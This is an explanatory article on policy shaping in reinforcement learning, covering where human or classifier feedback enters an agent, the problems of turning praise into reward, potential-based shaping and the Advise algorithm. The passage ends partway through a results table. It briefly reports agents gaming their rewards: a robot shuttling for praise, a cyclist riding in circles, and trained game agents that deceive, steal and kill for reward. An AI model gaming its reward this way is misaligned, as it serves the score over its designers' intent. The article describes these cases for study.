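# Policy shaping: using human or classifier feedback to change a reinforcement-learning agent's choice of actions

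## What policy shaping changes in a reinforcement-learning agent

Policy shaping is a group of reinforcement-learning methods that use feedback on an agent's actions to change which actions it chooses, without changing its reward. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its later behaviour. In policy shaping, the additional feedback may come from a person who watches and says "right" or "wrong", or from a classifier, which is a model trained to detect some property of an action, such as whether it deceives anyone.

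Researchers have used policy shaping for different purposes. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues named the method in *Policy Shaping* (2013). They wanted people without expertise to help an agent learn. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues started with agents that had finished learning. Those agents scored well in text-based games but deceived, stole and killed more often than an agent acting at random.

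### An agent with three actions

Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction in a park, where it can cut across a flower bed, follow the path, or stand still. The robot's situation at that moment is its state, and the three options are its actions. The designer rewards speed, so crossing the bed earns 1 point at once, while following the path earns nothing yet. Both lead to a spot from which the robot can still collect reward worth 2 points. Standing still earns nothing and ends the run.

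Later reward usually counts for less than immediate reward, and the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, sets how much less. With γ at 0.5, the 2 points waiting one step ahead count as 1. (Griffith and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments, so that distant reward counted almost in full.) Adding immediate and discounted later reward gives each action its Q-value, the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking the action in that state:

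- crossing the bed: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
- following the path: 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
- standing still: 0

A new agent does not know these numbers. In Q-learning, a common method, it starts from arbitrary values and corrects them after every step. If it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + learning rate × [ r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − old Q(s, a) ]

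The policy is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. One way to obtain it from Q-values is the softmax, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write as follows:

probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all actions b

For values of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The robot crosses the bed with probability 0.67, follows the path with probability 0.24 and stands still with probability 0.09. It is meant to sometimes take an action that looks worse, because an agent that always took the highest-valued action would never find out that a low estimate was wrong. This is called exploration. Another common rule, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with small probability ε.

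Some agents store adjustable preferences for actions instead of Q-values and compute action probabilities directly from those preferences. Policy shaping also applies to these agents because it requires only action probabilities or a chosen action to alter.

### Three places where feedback can enter

A gardener says "wrong" when a robot crosses a flower bed. The robot's reward measures speed but not damage to flowers, so the objection adds new information, and the designer has to decide which part of the agent it should change.

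In reward shaping, the designer adds the feedback to the reward. If "wrong" is worth, say, −2 points, adding it to the 1 point for speed makes the reward for crossing −1. The agent's behaviour changes only as it learns from the new reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, one more crossing moves the Q-value from 2 to 1, and repeated crossings bring it towards 0. Najar and Chetouani point out that the effect also spreads to earlier actions. Q-learning computes the value of each action partly from the best value in the next state, so any earlier action that leads to this junction loses value too. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the gardener meant to criticise only the last step or also the route to it.

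The designer can instead apply the feedback to the learned values. In this example, the designer subtracts 2 from the stored Q-value of crossing, which immediately drops to 0. Najar and Chetouani call this value shaping. The rationale is that a person who says "wrong" has judged the action as a whole, so the agent should treat the remark as an estimate of the action's value rather than as one reward among many.

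The third option is to change the choice of action and leave the reward and Q-values as they are. Suppose the gardener's remark alone implies probabilities of 0.2 for crossing, 0.4 for the path and 0.4 for standing still. These probabilities are called a feedback policy. The robot multiplies each one by its own probability for the same action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The results are 0.50 for crossing, 0.37 for the path and 0.13 for standing still.

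| Where the feedback enters | Q-values afterwards | Probabilities (cross, path, stand still) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Reward, after one further crossing | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Learned values | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| Action choice | 2, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.37, 0.13 |

The sizes of the shifts in the table mean little, since they depend on the invented −2 and feedback policy. The Q-value column matters more, because it shows that when feedback is applied at the action choice, the robot's estimated value of crossing the bed stays at 2. If the gardener withdraws the objection, the old probabilities return at once. While an agent is still learning, however, shaping can change its Q-values indirectly. A robot that crosses the bed less often gathers less experience of crossing and more of the path, so its Q-values may come to differ from those of an unshaped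 robot. This cannot happen in an agent whose parameters stay fixed.

### Where authors draw the boundary

Policy shaping applies the third kind of feedback to the agent's choice of actions. Most authors would accept this description, but they disagree about what else the term covers and which methods count as policy shaping.

Najar and Chetouani divide the field by the stage at which advice enters. They count four stages, one more than in the robot example: reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing. In decision biasing, advice steers the output at the moment of choice, for instance by reducing the list of available actions, without changing the policy or requiring the agent to build a model of the advice. Their policy shaping includes methods that keep a model of the teacher and consult it at each decision, as well as methods that use feedback to adjust the policy's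 stored parameters.

The same calculation can count as policy shaping or value shaping, depending on whether the robot keeps the result. If the robot subtracts 2 from the value of crossing, picks the action with the highest result and then discards the subtraction, it follows the path while its stored values remain 2, 1 and 0. Najar and Chetouani class this procedure, known as action biasing, as policy shaping. If the robot keeps the reduced value, they class it as value shaping.

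Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "policy shaping" for action advice that directly updates the agent's behaviour, which requires a user who knows at least part of a good policy. They put methods that take "good" or "bad" as input in a separate category, guided exploration, because such methods generally remove a "bad" action from the available choices and so bias the selection of actions, not the policy. That is a fair description of pruning, but it poorly fits the work that gave policy shaping its name. Griffith and colleagues explicitly reject pruning because a person's labels may be mistaken or sparse, and their method lowers an action's probability without removing the action. The survey's own table of selected works also lists, under policy shaping, a system for the games Pac-Man and Frogger that learns from critique.

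For Griffith and colleagues, whether a method counts as policy shaping depends on how it interprets feedback. They treat "right" or "wrong" as a label on whether the action was the best one, and so as direct information about the policy. In their view, action biasing doesn't qualify because, although it changes the agent's choice of action, it first converts the label into a number of points.

Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, use "policy shaping" both for every strategy that brings human guidance into reinforcement learning, including reward shaping, and for one of those strategies. Their own method is policy shaping in the narrower sense. In their running example, a vehicle crosses a frozen lake and an adviser rates individual tiles (−2 for a hole, +2 for the goal). Each rating changes the probability of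 the moves that lead to that tile.

More recently, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, classifies methods by whether they add to the task reward, replace it, redistribute or relabel it, or leave it unchanged and act elsewhere. Policy shaping belongs to the last category, which Bahrpeyma calls "reward-adjacent adaptive guidance". This category is much wider than policy shaping and includes methods that change the sequence of training tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers, beginning with Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999, have worked out conditions under which an added reward leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged. Bahrpeyma restricts those results to methods that add to the reward, so they do not cover policy shaping, which needs separate arguments.

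From here on, policy shaping means using outside feedback to directly change the agent's action probabilities or choice of action. This includes pruning, decision biasing, action biasing, methods that multiply or average two sets of probabilities, and methods that use feedback to adjust a stored policy without going through the reward. It excludes feedback added to the reward and feedback written into the Q-values that the agent continues to learn from. Unlike Griffith and colleagues' stricter test, this definition includes some methods that require a designer to decide how many points a "wrong" is worth.

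Two related techniques also use human judgement and are easy to confuse with policy shaping. In learning from demonstration, the teacher performs the task. The gardener drives the robot along the path, and the robot learns from the recording. In policy shaping, the gardener only has to watch and comment, which suits people who can recognise a good action but could not carry it out. The other technique, also used to train large language models, is to train a reward model on human preferences. People compare two runs, or two answers, and say which is better. A model learns from many such comparisons to predict a score, and the agent then trains to maximise that score. Bahrpeyma classifies this technique as reward replacement because the human judgement reaches the agent as reward.

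### From praise to deployed classifiers

The earliest work in this line used praise and criticism as reward. In 2001 Charles Isbell and colleagues used this approach with Cobot, a software agent whose many users together created its reward function. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi name it as one of the first reinforcement-learning systems with a human in the loop. Starting in 2010, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone tried eight ways of combining a person's feedback with the task reward. Griffith and colleagues report that the two that consistently did best, action biasing and control sharing, both changed how the agent selected actions. In control sharing, the feedback determines some of the agent's decisions. In 2013 Griffith and colleagues, including Isbell, introduced the name "policy shaping" and Advise, an algorithm that turns "right" and "wrong" labels into action probabilities. Later work used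 classifiers instead of people to judge actions. Mujtaba and colleagues trace this step to Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021 and Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2023, who used classifiers while the agent was still learning. Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which appeared online in November 2025, applies the classifiers to agents that have already been trained.

Feedback in policy shaping originally favoured the same behaviour as the reward, but later work has used it to discourage behaviour that may be rewarded. Griffith and colleagues tested their method with a simulated teacher that used hand-made labels of the optimal action in every state, and they measured success by the reward collected. The feedback helped the agent learn the rewarded behaviour faster, and an agent with enough experience could in principle do without the teacher. Mujtaba and colleagues use classifiers to identify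 deception, theft and killing, which the games may well reward. More practice at such a game does not teach the agent to avoid this behaviour, so the shaping has to continue for as long as the agent is running, and it may lower the agent's score. The gardener also has to keep giving feedback, because a robot that learns only from a reward for speed will go on crossing the flower bed however long it trains.

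## Why feedback is hard to express as a reward

A designer who adds feedback to the reward has to pick a number for each remark, such as the −2 points for the gardener's "wrong". Griffith and colleagues gave this as one reason for leaving the reward alone, and observed that earlier designers had usually set the number by hand for each task. The argument from reward ambiguity is that a badly chosen number can not only slow learning but also, more seriously, make the robot prefer behaviour nobody wanted. People judge the action they have just seen, but a reward needs a size. The right size depends on the task and on how reliable the person is, and a wrong size can change which behaviour earns the most.

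### From a remark to a number

A teacher might expect a learner to collect as much praise as possible, or to take each piece of feedback as a comment on its last action. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a virtual animal-training task in which these two expectations lead to different patterns of feedback. In one experiment people judged isolated actions, and in the other they taught a learner over time. In both experiments, people's feedback better fit the second expectation. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, later made the same comparison and again concluded that people use feedback to communicate.

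To use a comment as a reward, a designer must assign it a number, and the same comment can lead to different behaviour depending on the number chosen. At the junction in the park, crossing the flower bed had a Q-value of 2, following the path 1 and standing still 0. If the gardener's "wrong" subtracts half a point, crossing drops to 1.5 once the robot has relearned its values, and it still has the highest value. If "wrong" subtracts 1.5 points, crossing drops to 0.5 and following the path has the highest value. If it subtracts 3 points, crossing drops to −1, and a robot that found the path blocked would stand still rather than cross.

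The right number also varies between tasks and between people. Griffith and colleagues tried 1 to 1,000 points for reward shaping and settled on 100 in Pac-Man but 1 in Frogger, although a win earned 500 points in both games. In their tests of action biasing, which adds the points when the agent chooses an action, 1,000 points helped in Pac-Man when 80% of the labels were correct but did serious harm when only 55% were. At 55%, a person calls a bad action "right" almost half the time, and a large number makes the agent act on each mistake.

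### A praise loop

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel to the park gate, and the gardener's praise adds 1 point whenever it steps from the lawn onto the path. The robot can step back onto the lawn and earn the praise again. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless shuttling is worth

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

Delivering the parcel earns the robot at most 10. A robot that maximises its reward will shuttle back and forth forever, and more training will only make it better at shuttling.

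How much praise is safe depends on the discount factor, which the designer chooses and the gardener never sees.

| Discount factor | Value of the endless loop, with praise worth 1 | Praise at which the loop is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.5 |

An attentive gardener would presumably object when the robot stepped back. If the robot lost 1 point for every backward step, the loop would be worth only about 0.5. But people tend to give more praise than criticism. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, cites earlier work by Isbell and colleagues for this finding. If the gardener criticised only half of the backward steps, the loop would still be worth about 25. The gardener might also lose patience and stop praising. That would end the loop if praise reached the robot only at the moment the gardener gave it,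 but not if the system stored past praise and kept rewarding the robot for it.

Loops of this kind have occurred in practice. They were the reason for the 1-point limit in Frogger, and in Pac-Man a ghost chased the agent out of them. Such rewards can also come from sources other than people. Bahrpeyma recounts the standard example, from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in 1998. A simulated cyclist earned extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

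The calculation assumes that the agent adds up future praise. TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone, learns to predict a person's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction, without considering later feedback. Repeating a loop therefore doesn't build up a larger total, so the argument is a stronger objection to accumulating praise as reward than to representing praise as a number.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

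Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives

extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

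This is potential-based shaping. An agent earns the extra reward by moving to a state with higher potential and pays it back by returning.

If the lawn has a potential of 0 and the path has a potential of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, stepping onto the path earns 0.99 × 1.01 − 0 = 1, the same as the original praise. Stepping back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1.01 = −1.01, which is discounted to −1 because it comes one step later. The praise loop therefore adds nothing, however often the robot repeats it, and the 10 points at the gate are again the best reward available.

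The same cancellation happens on any route. Each state along the way contributes its potential once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After n steps only the two ends remain:

total extra reward = γⁿ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

On an endless route, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. For a route that ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. Every route from a given starting state then receives the same total extra reward, so the extra reward cannot change which route is best. If the lawn had a nonzero potential, a single round trip from it would add a small amount, but going back and forth forever would add the same total as any other route from the lawn.

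Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task, though multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless. The potential form largely solves the problem of size, at least in theory, because multiplying every potential by 100 still leaves the totals equal. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found potential-based terms much more tolerant of rescaling than ordinary shaping terms, though the robot learned only marginally faster with them.

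The theorem is also relevant to a different problem, called reward ambiguity, which arises when researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour and many functions fit the data equally well. For instance, two functions that differ only by a potential-based term have the same best policy, so nobody can tell them apart by watching that policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave the best policies intact and describes in general how combining several kinds of data can narrow the choice. More data would not show how many points a gardener's "wrong" is worth, because the gardener never had a number in mind.

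### Why spontaneous feedback does not cancel

To meet the potential-based condition, a gardener who praised the agent for moving from lawn to path would have to give a matching penalty every time it moved back, even when the gardener was not watching. Griffith and colleagues point out that people's feedback breaks the condition because it is infrequent and sometimes inconsistent with the best policy.

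Even perfect attention would not help with the flower bed, because crossing it and following the path lead to the same spot. A potential attached to states gives both actions the same extra reward, so it can't express the gardener's objection. Potential-based shaping also guarantees that the task's best policy stays the best, which suits a teacher who wants to help the robot deliver parcels sooner. But the gardener wants the robot to stop doing something that the task rewards, and no extra reward that preserves the best policy can achieve that.

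Cederborg and colleagues, who tested policy shaping with 26 human teachers, point out that if only the final result matters, a teacher who gives rewards along the way must make their total independent of the path taken, which requires keeping track of an enormous amount of information. The teacher must also predict what the robot will do later. Suppose the gardener's robot knocks over a rack of five pots and then stands them up one by one, earning 1 point of praise for each. With a discount of 0.99 per step, those points are worth about 4.85 when the rack falls. The penalty for knocking over the rack must be larger than that, or the robot gains by knocking pots over and standing them up again, and the gardener has to set the penalty before knowing how many pots the robot will stand up. A gardener who only has to say whether each action was good can label knocking over the rack "wrong" and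 standing up each pot "right".

Cederborg and colleagues contrast this with dancing, where only the steps count and the dancer may finish in the same place whichever steps they take. They argue that treating feedback on dancing as a judgement of actions is right almost by definition. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two, as with the gardener, who cares both that the parcel arrives and that the flowers survive.

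### Feedback that depends on how well the agent is doing

Even if we treat a remark as a comment on an action, we still don't know what the person is comparing the action with. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

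Each dog's behaviour was scripted. For two rounds the dog behaved according to its label, and in the third round every dog took the alright route. Participants rated each step on a slider coded from −50 to 50. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third round, which was the same in every group.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
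|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward a step when it improved on the agent's current behaviour and punish the same step when it did not. No fixed reward for that step could match both reactions. MacGlashan and colleagues applied this criticism to policy shaping too, because Griffith and colleagues' method also assumes that a label does not depend on the agent's current behaviour. If a gardener says "right" to a detour while the robot is still trampling flowers and "wrong" to the same detour a week later, adding up the labels mixes two standards.

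MacGlashan and colleagues proposed modelling feedback as an advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the average Q-value of the agent's current choices. For example, an agent might have three actions with Q-values of 0, 1 and 2. If it nearly always takes the worst action, the average is about 0 and the middle action's advantage is about +1. Once it nearly always takes the best action, the average is about 2 and the middle action's advantage is about −1. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero, which fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves.

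The dog experiment supports the general claim better than it supports this formula. When an alright dog repeats its usual step, that step has an advantage of about zero, yet people punished it. On average they punished it more than the good dog's lapse, though the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The experiment also used only one grid, and people gave feedback on a graded slider. They might respond differently if they could choose only "right" or "wrong".

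COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, uses feedback to adjust the policy's parameters directly. Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, in proportion to the number the trainer gives. COACH is a form of policy shaping because it never turns the feedback into a reward. MacGlashan and colleagues also use the term "policy shaping" for a teaching strategy in which the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticises it once it no longer is. They proved that if the feedback equals the action's advantage or Q-value, COACH settles on a policy that no small change can improve. A real trainer can only estimate these values by watching the agent.

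One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of the five. The team also showed how much the size of a reward can affect TAMER. They taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added into one large value. When they later rewarded it once for staying still with both a ball and a cylinder present, it drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and so lowered TAMER's estimate for staying. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The researchers designed this test to expose the flaw, so it does not show how often the flaw appears in ordinary use.

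### Labels carry assumptions too

Treating "right" and "wrong" as labels on actions avoids having to choose how many points each is worth, but it relies on other assumptions. Griffith and colleagues explicitly assume that the person knows the right answer and that any errors arise when the feedback is transmitted to the agent. They also assume that each state has one best action and that each label refers to the action the agent has just performed. They leave for later work how to handle labels that do not.

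When an agent acts quickly, feedback can arrive many actions after the one it was meant to judge. People react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event, and the wheeled robot used by MacGlashan and colleagues chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so 6 to 24 further actions could pass before feedback arrived. They dealt with this by applying feedback to the action six steps earlier and spreading some of its effect over still older actions. People also use feedback for purposes other than judging. Cederborg and colleagues cite studies in which teachers pressed an evaluation button to encourage the learner or to comment on what they hoped it would do next. Teachers did this less when Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal gave them a separate button for encouragement.

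Griffith and colleagues' method requires an estimate of consistency, the probability that a label is correct, instead of a reward size. This is an improvement because a designer can check how often a person is right and need not revise the estimate when the task grows. But the estimate doesn't measure whether the person understands the task. For example, a gardener who has never delivered a parcel may confidently label a path "right" even though it floods every afternoon.

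A reward given for results can reflect the flood. Someone who cannot judge a single turn can still see whether the parcel arrived, and a reward given only at the end satisfies Cederborg and colleagues' requirement without any bookkeeping, because it depends only on the outcome. However, it gives the robot little guidance along the way. People's rewards have also worked well. Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* cites several studies in which such rewards were a powerful signal for learning, and MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge successes in controlling a prosthetic arm and in an online chat room. Reward ambiguity is therefore most serious when step-by-step remarks are added to a reward that the agent sums over a long future.

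### Shaping rewards that adapt

Recent work on reward shaping keeps the extra reward but lets it change during training. Bahrpeyma argues for this because guidance that helps a beginner may be of little use to a competent agent. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potentials can be updated at every step without creating loops or changing the best policy. The designer uses the new potential for the state the agent enters and the previous one for the state it leaves, so the terms cancel as before.

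This offers a way to use human judgement without asking people to assign points. Bahrpeyma cites 2026 work by Müller and Kudenko in which models that process images and text update the potentials from preferences between whole runs. Someone comparing two runs does not have to balance praise and blame at each step, because the potential form balances them. Bahrpeyma cautions that existing theory gives little direct guidance on how changing bonuses behave in modern systems, which approximate their values with neural networks and learn repeatedly from stored experience. If the guarantee does hold, it again rules out objections like the gardener's.

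In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) defends learned shaping for language models. A small neural network, trained beforehand on 64 auxiliary tasks, adds a bonus to the reward for each answer. Chu reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with this method had a win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, compared with 86.9% for the best competing method.

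Chu also claims that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, because its total depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished answer, which the language model chooses. Unless every finished answer has a potential of zero, the bonus gives some answers a higher total than others and can change which is best. Chu trains the network to help separate preferred answers from rejected ones, which a bonus with the same total for every answer could not do. Chu also reports that small departures from the potential form were beneficial. If the higher scores are real, they probably come from a bonus that changes the model's objective. A designer may want that change, but then has to decide how much weight to give the bonus, which Chu set at 0.3.

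## Turning "right" and "wrong" labels into action probabilities

Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping with an algorithm called Advise. It uses all the labels a teacher has given so far to compute the probability that each action is the best one in its state, instead of assigning points to praise or criticism. The agent then combines these probabilities with its own action probabilities. The designer has to supply one number about the teacher, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct.

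### Counting the labels

Further along the delivery robot's route, three paths lead to the park gate: past the pond, through the rose garden and across the playground. The robot has tried all three, and the gardener has commented on some of the attempts.

| Path | "Right" labels | "Wrong" labels | Difference (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rose garden | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Playground | 0 | 1 | −1 |

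Only the difference between the two counts, written Δ, enters the calculation. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" have the same effect as two "right" labels alone. Each action then receives a score:

score of a = C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

If the gardener's labels are correct 80% of the time, C is 0.8 and the scores are:

- pond: 0.8² × 0.2^(0 − 1) = 0.64 × 5 = 3.2
- rose garden: 0.8⁰ × 0.2^(2 − 1) = 0.2
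- playground: 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2^(2 + 0) = 1.25 × 0.04 = 0.05

The scores add up to 3.45, but probabilities must add up to 1, so we divide each score by 3.45. The resulting feedback policy gives the pond a probability of 0.93, the rose garden 0.06 and the playground 0.01.

There is a quicker way to reach the same result. Dividing every score by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, and dividing by (1 − C) raised to the sum of all the differences reduces the formula to

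weight of a = [C / (1 − C)]^Δ(a)

At C = 0.8, the fraction in brackets is 4. Each "right" multiplies an action's weight by 4 and each "wrong" divides it by 4, so the three paths have weights of 16, 1 and 0.25. A single mistaken label has a limited effect because one correct label cancels it.

### Deriving the formula from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Griffith and colleagues treat all the hypotheses as equally likely at the start, so applying the rule only requires comparing how probable the evidence would be under each of them.

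Take the pond path alone. If it is the best path, the gardener says "right" with probability 0.8 and "wrong" with probability 0.2, so three "right" labels and one "wrong" have a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. If it is not the best path, every "right" is a mistake, and the same labels have a probability of 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. (The labels could have come in four different orders, but that factor is the same in both cases and cancels.) The probability that the pond path is best is therefore

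0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.94

For u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones, the general form is

C^u × (1 − C)^v / [ C^u × (1 − C)^v + (1 − C)^u × C^v ]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^v × (1 − C)^v leaves

C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ], where Δ = u − v

which explains why only the difference matters.

The same calculation gives 0.5 for the rose garden and 0.2 for the playground. The three numbers do not add up to 1, and they need not, because nothing so far rules out several paths being equally good. Griffith and colleagues now add the assumption that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind for each state. That leaves three hypotheses, and each has to account for all the labels together. If the pond path is best, the other two are not, so the probability of the whole set of labels is a product with one term for each path:

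- pond best: 0.1024 × 0.16 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0131
- rose garden best: 0.0064 × 0.16 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0008
- playground best: 0.0064 × 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0002

Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01 again. Dividing each path's term by its own C^v × (1 − C)^v, as before, turns the products into the score formula. The path named in the hypothesis then contributes C^Δ, and every other path contributes (1 − C)^Δ.

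The rose garden's own labels cancel out, which leaves its probability at 0.5. Adding the assumption that only one path can be best lowers it to 0.06, because praise for the pond path then also counts against the rose garden.

### Multiplying by the agent's own probabilities

The robot has also learned from its deliveries. Suppose its own policy gives the pond path a probability of 0.2, the rose garden 0.5 and the playground 0.3. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products.

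| Path | Robot's own policy | Feedback policy | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.186 | 0.85 |
| Rose garden | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| Playground | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

The robot now strongly favours a path that it would rarely have chosen on its own. Most of that shift depends on assuming that only one action is best. If the separate probabilities of 0.94, 0.5 and 0.2 replaced the feedback policy, the robot would still choose the rose garden most often, with probability 0.50, compared with 0.38 for the pond.

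Griffith and colleagues justify multiplying the two policies as the optimal way to combine two sources of evidence whose errors are independent. A reviewer objected that multiplying gives both sources equal weight, even if one is less reliable. They replied that the probabilities already account for reliability. If C is close to 0.5, the feedback policy is nearly flat, and multiplying by it leaves the agent's own policy almost unchanged. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this multiplication rule.

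This reply holds only if the agent's own probabilities also reflect how much it knows. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a bell-shaped distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. To obtain a policy, the program draws a value at random from each action's distribution, records which action has the highest value, and repeats this many times. An action that comes out highest in half of the draws gets a probability of 0.5. In practice this learner becomes confident too quickly, so Griffith and colleagues added a parameter to make it explore more. Advise needs only one number about the teacher, C, but they also had to tune this parameter by hand, to 0.5 in one game and 0.0001 in the other.

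The same reviewer objected that counting labels already converts them to values. Griffith and colleagues answered that Δ only serves to estimate which action is best, and never mixes with the values inside the learning algorithm. That is true of their own system. With a softmax agent the distinction is thinner, because multiplying by the feedback policy has exactly the same effect as adding

Δ × ln[C / (1 − C)]

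to each Q-value at the moment of choice. At C = 0.8, each label is worth about 1.39 points. Such a bonus would matter at the junction where the robot's Q-values were 2, 1 and 0, but would hardly register in a game where a win earns 500 points, unless the designer first rescaled the Q-values. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, combined Advise with an agent of this kind. Advise removes the need to choose the number of points by hand only if the agent's probabilities measure how likely each action is to be best, as they do in Bayesian Q-learning. Otherwise the choice returns as a decision about how to scale the Q-values.

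### The three rival methods

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping. Their versions of these three methods first convert "right" into a reward of +r and "wrong" into −r, and store the result in a table, H. A second table, B, sets how strongly the stored feedback counts. The entry in B for a given state and action rises by 1 each time the teacher labels that action in that state, and falls by 0.001 at every time step without such a label.

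- Action biasing takes the action with the highest value of Q + B × H.
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest H with probability B, capped at 1. The rest of the time the agent chooses by its usual method.
- Reward shaping adds B × H to the reward from which the agent learns.

These methods come from *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, in which Knox and Stone (2012) compared them on two standard control problems, driving a car up a hill and keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart. A fourth method, Q augmentation, added the feedback to the Q-values both when the agent chose an action and when it updated its estimates. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation, while reward shaping made no significant difference on the cart even at its best setting. Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly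 it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it interfered with the learning of values.

That conclusion favours policy shaping in general, including methods that convert feedback to points, but it may not hold when the teacher makes many mistakes. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 comparison, reports a case with more error-prone human input in which action biasing and control sharing did far worse than reward shaping.

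The versions that Griffith and colleagues tested were also simpler than the originals. Knox and Stone trained a model to predict the person's feedback, so a comment on one situation also affected similar ones, which doesn't happen when feedback is stored in a table. They deliberately let the influence of feedback fade, because they regarded the task reward as the only definition of good behaviour and wanted the agent to end up learning alone.

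### Results in Pac-Man and Frogger

Both test games were very small. Pac-Man had a 5 by 5 board with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent earned 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and it lost 500 if the ghost caught it. Frogger had a 4 by 4 board with two cars and two water hazards. The agent earned 500 points for crossing the road and lost 500 if it was run over or jumped into the water. In both games, it lost 1 point per time step.

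The simulated teacher, which worked from hand-made labels of the best actions, let Griffith and colleagues control the quality of the feedback. It commented on an action with probability L, and its comment was correct with probability C. They tested four combinations of L and C over 300 episodes, or rounds of the game, and averaged the learning curves over 500 runs.

The scores below give the gain or loss in total reward over those episodes, relative to the same learner without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. A score of 0 means feedback made no difference, and a negative score means it lowered the reward.

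| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1.0, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| L = 1.0, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
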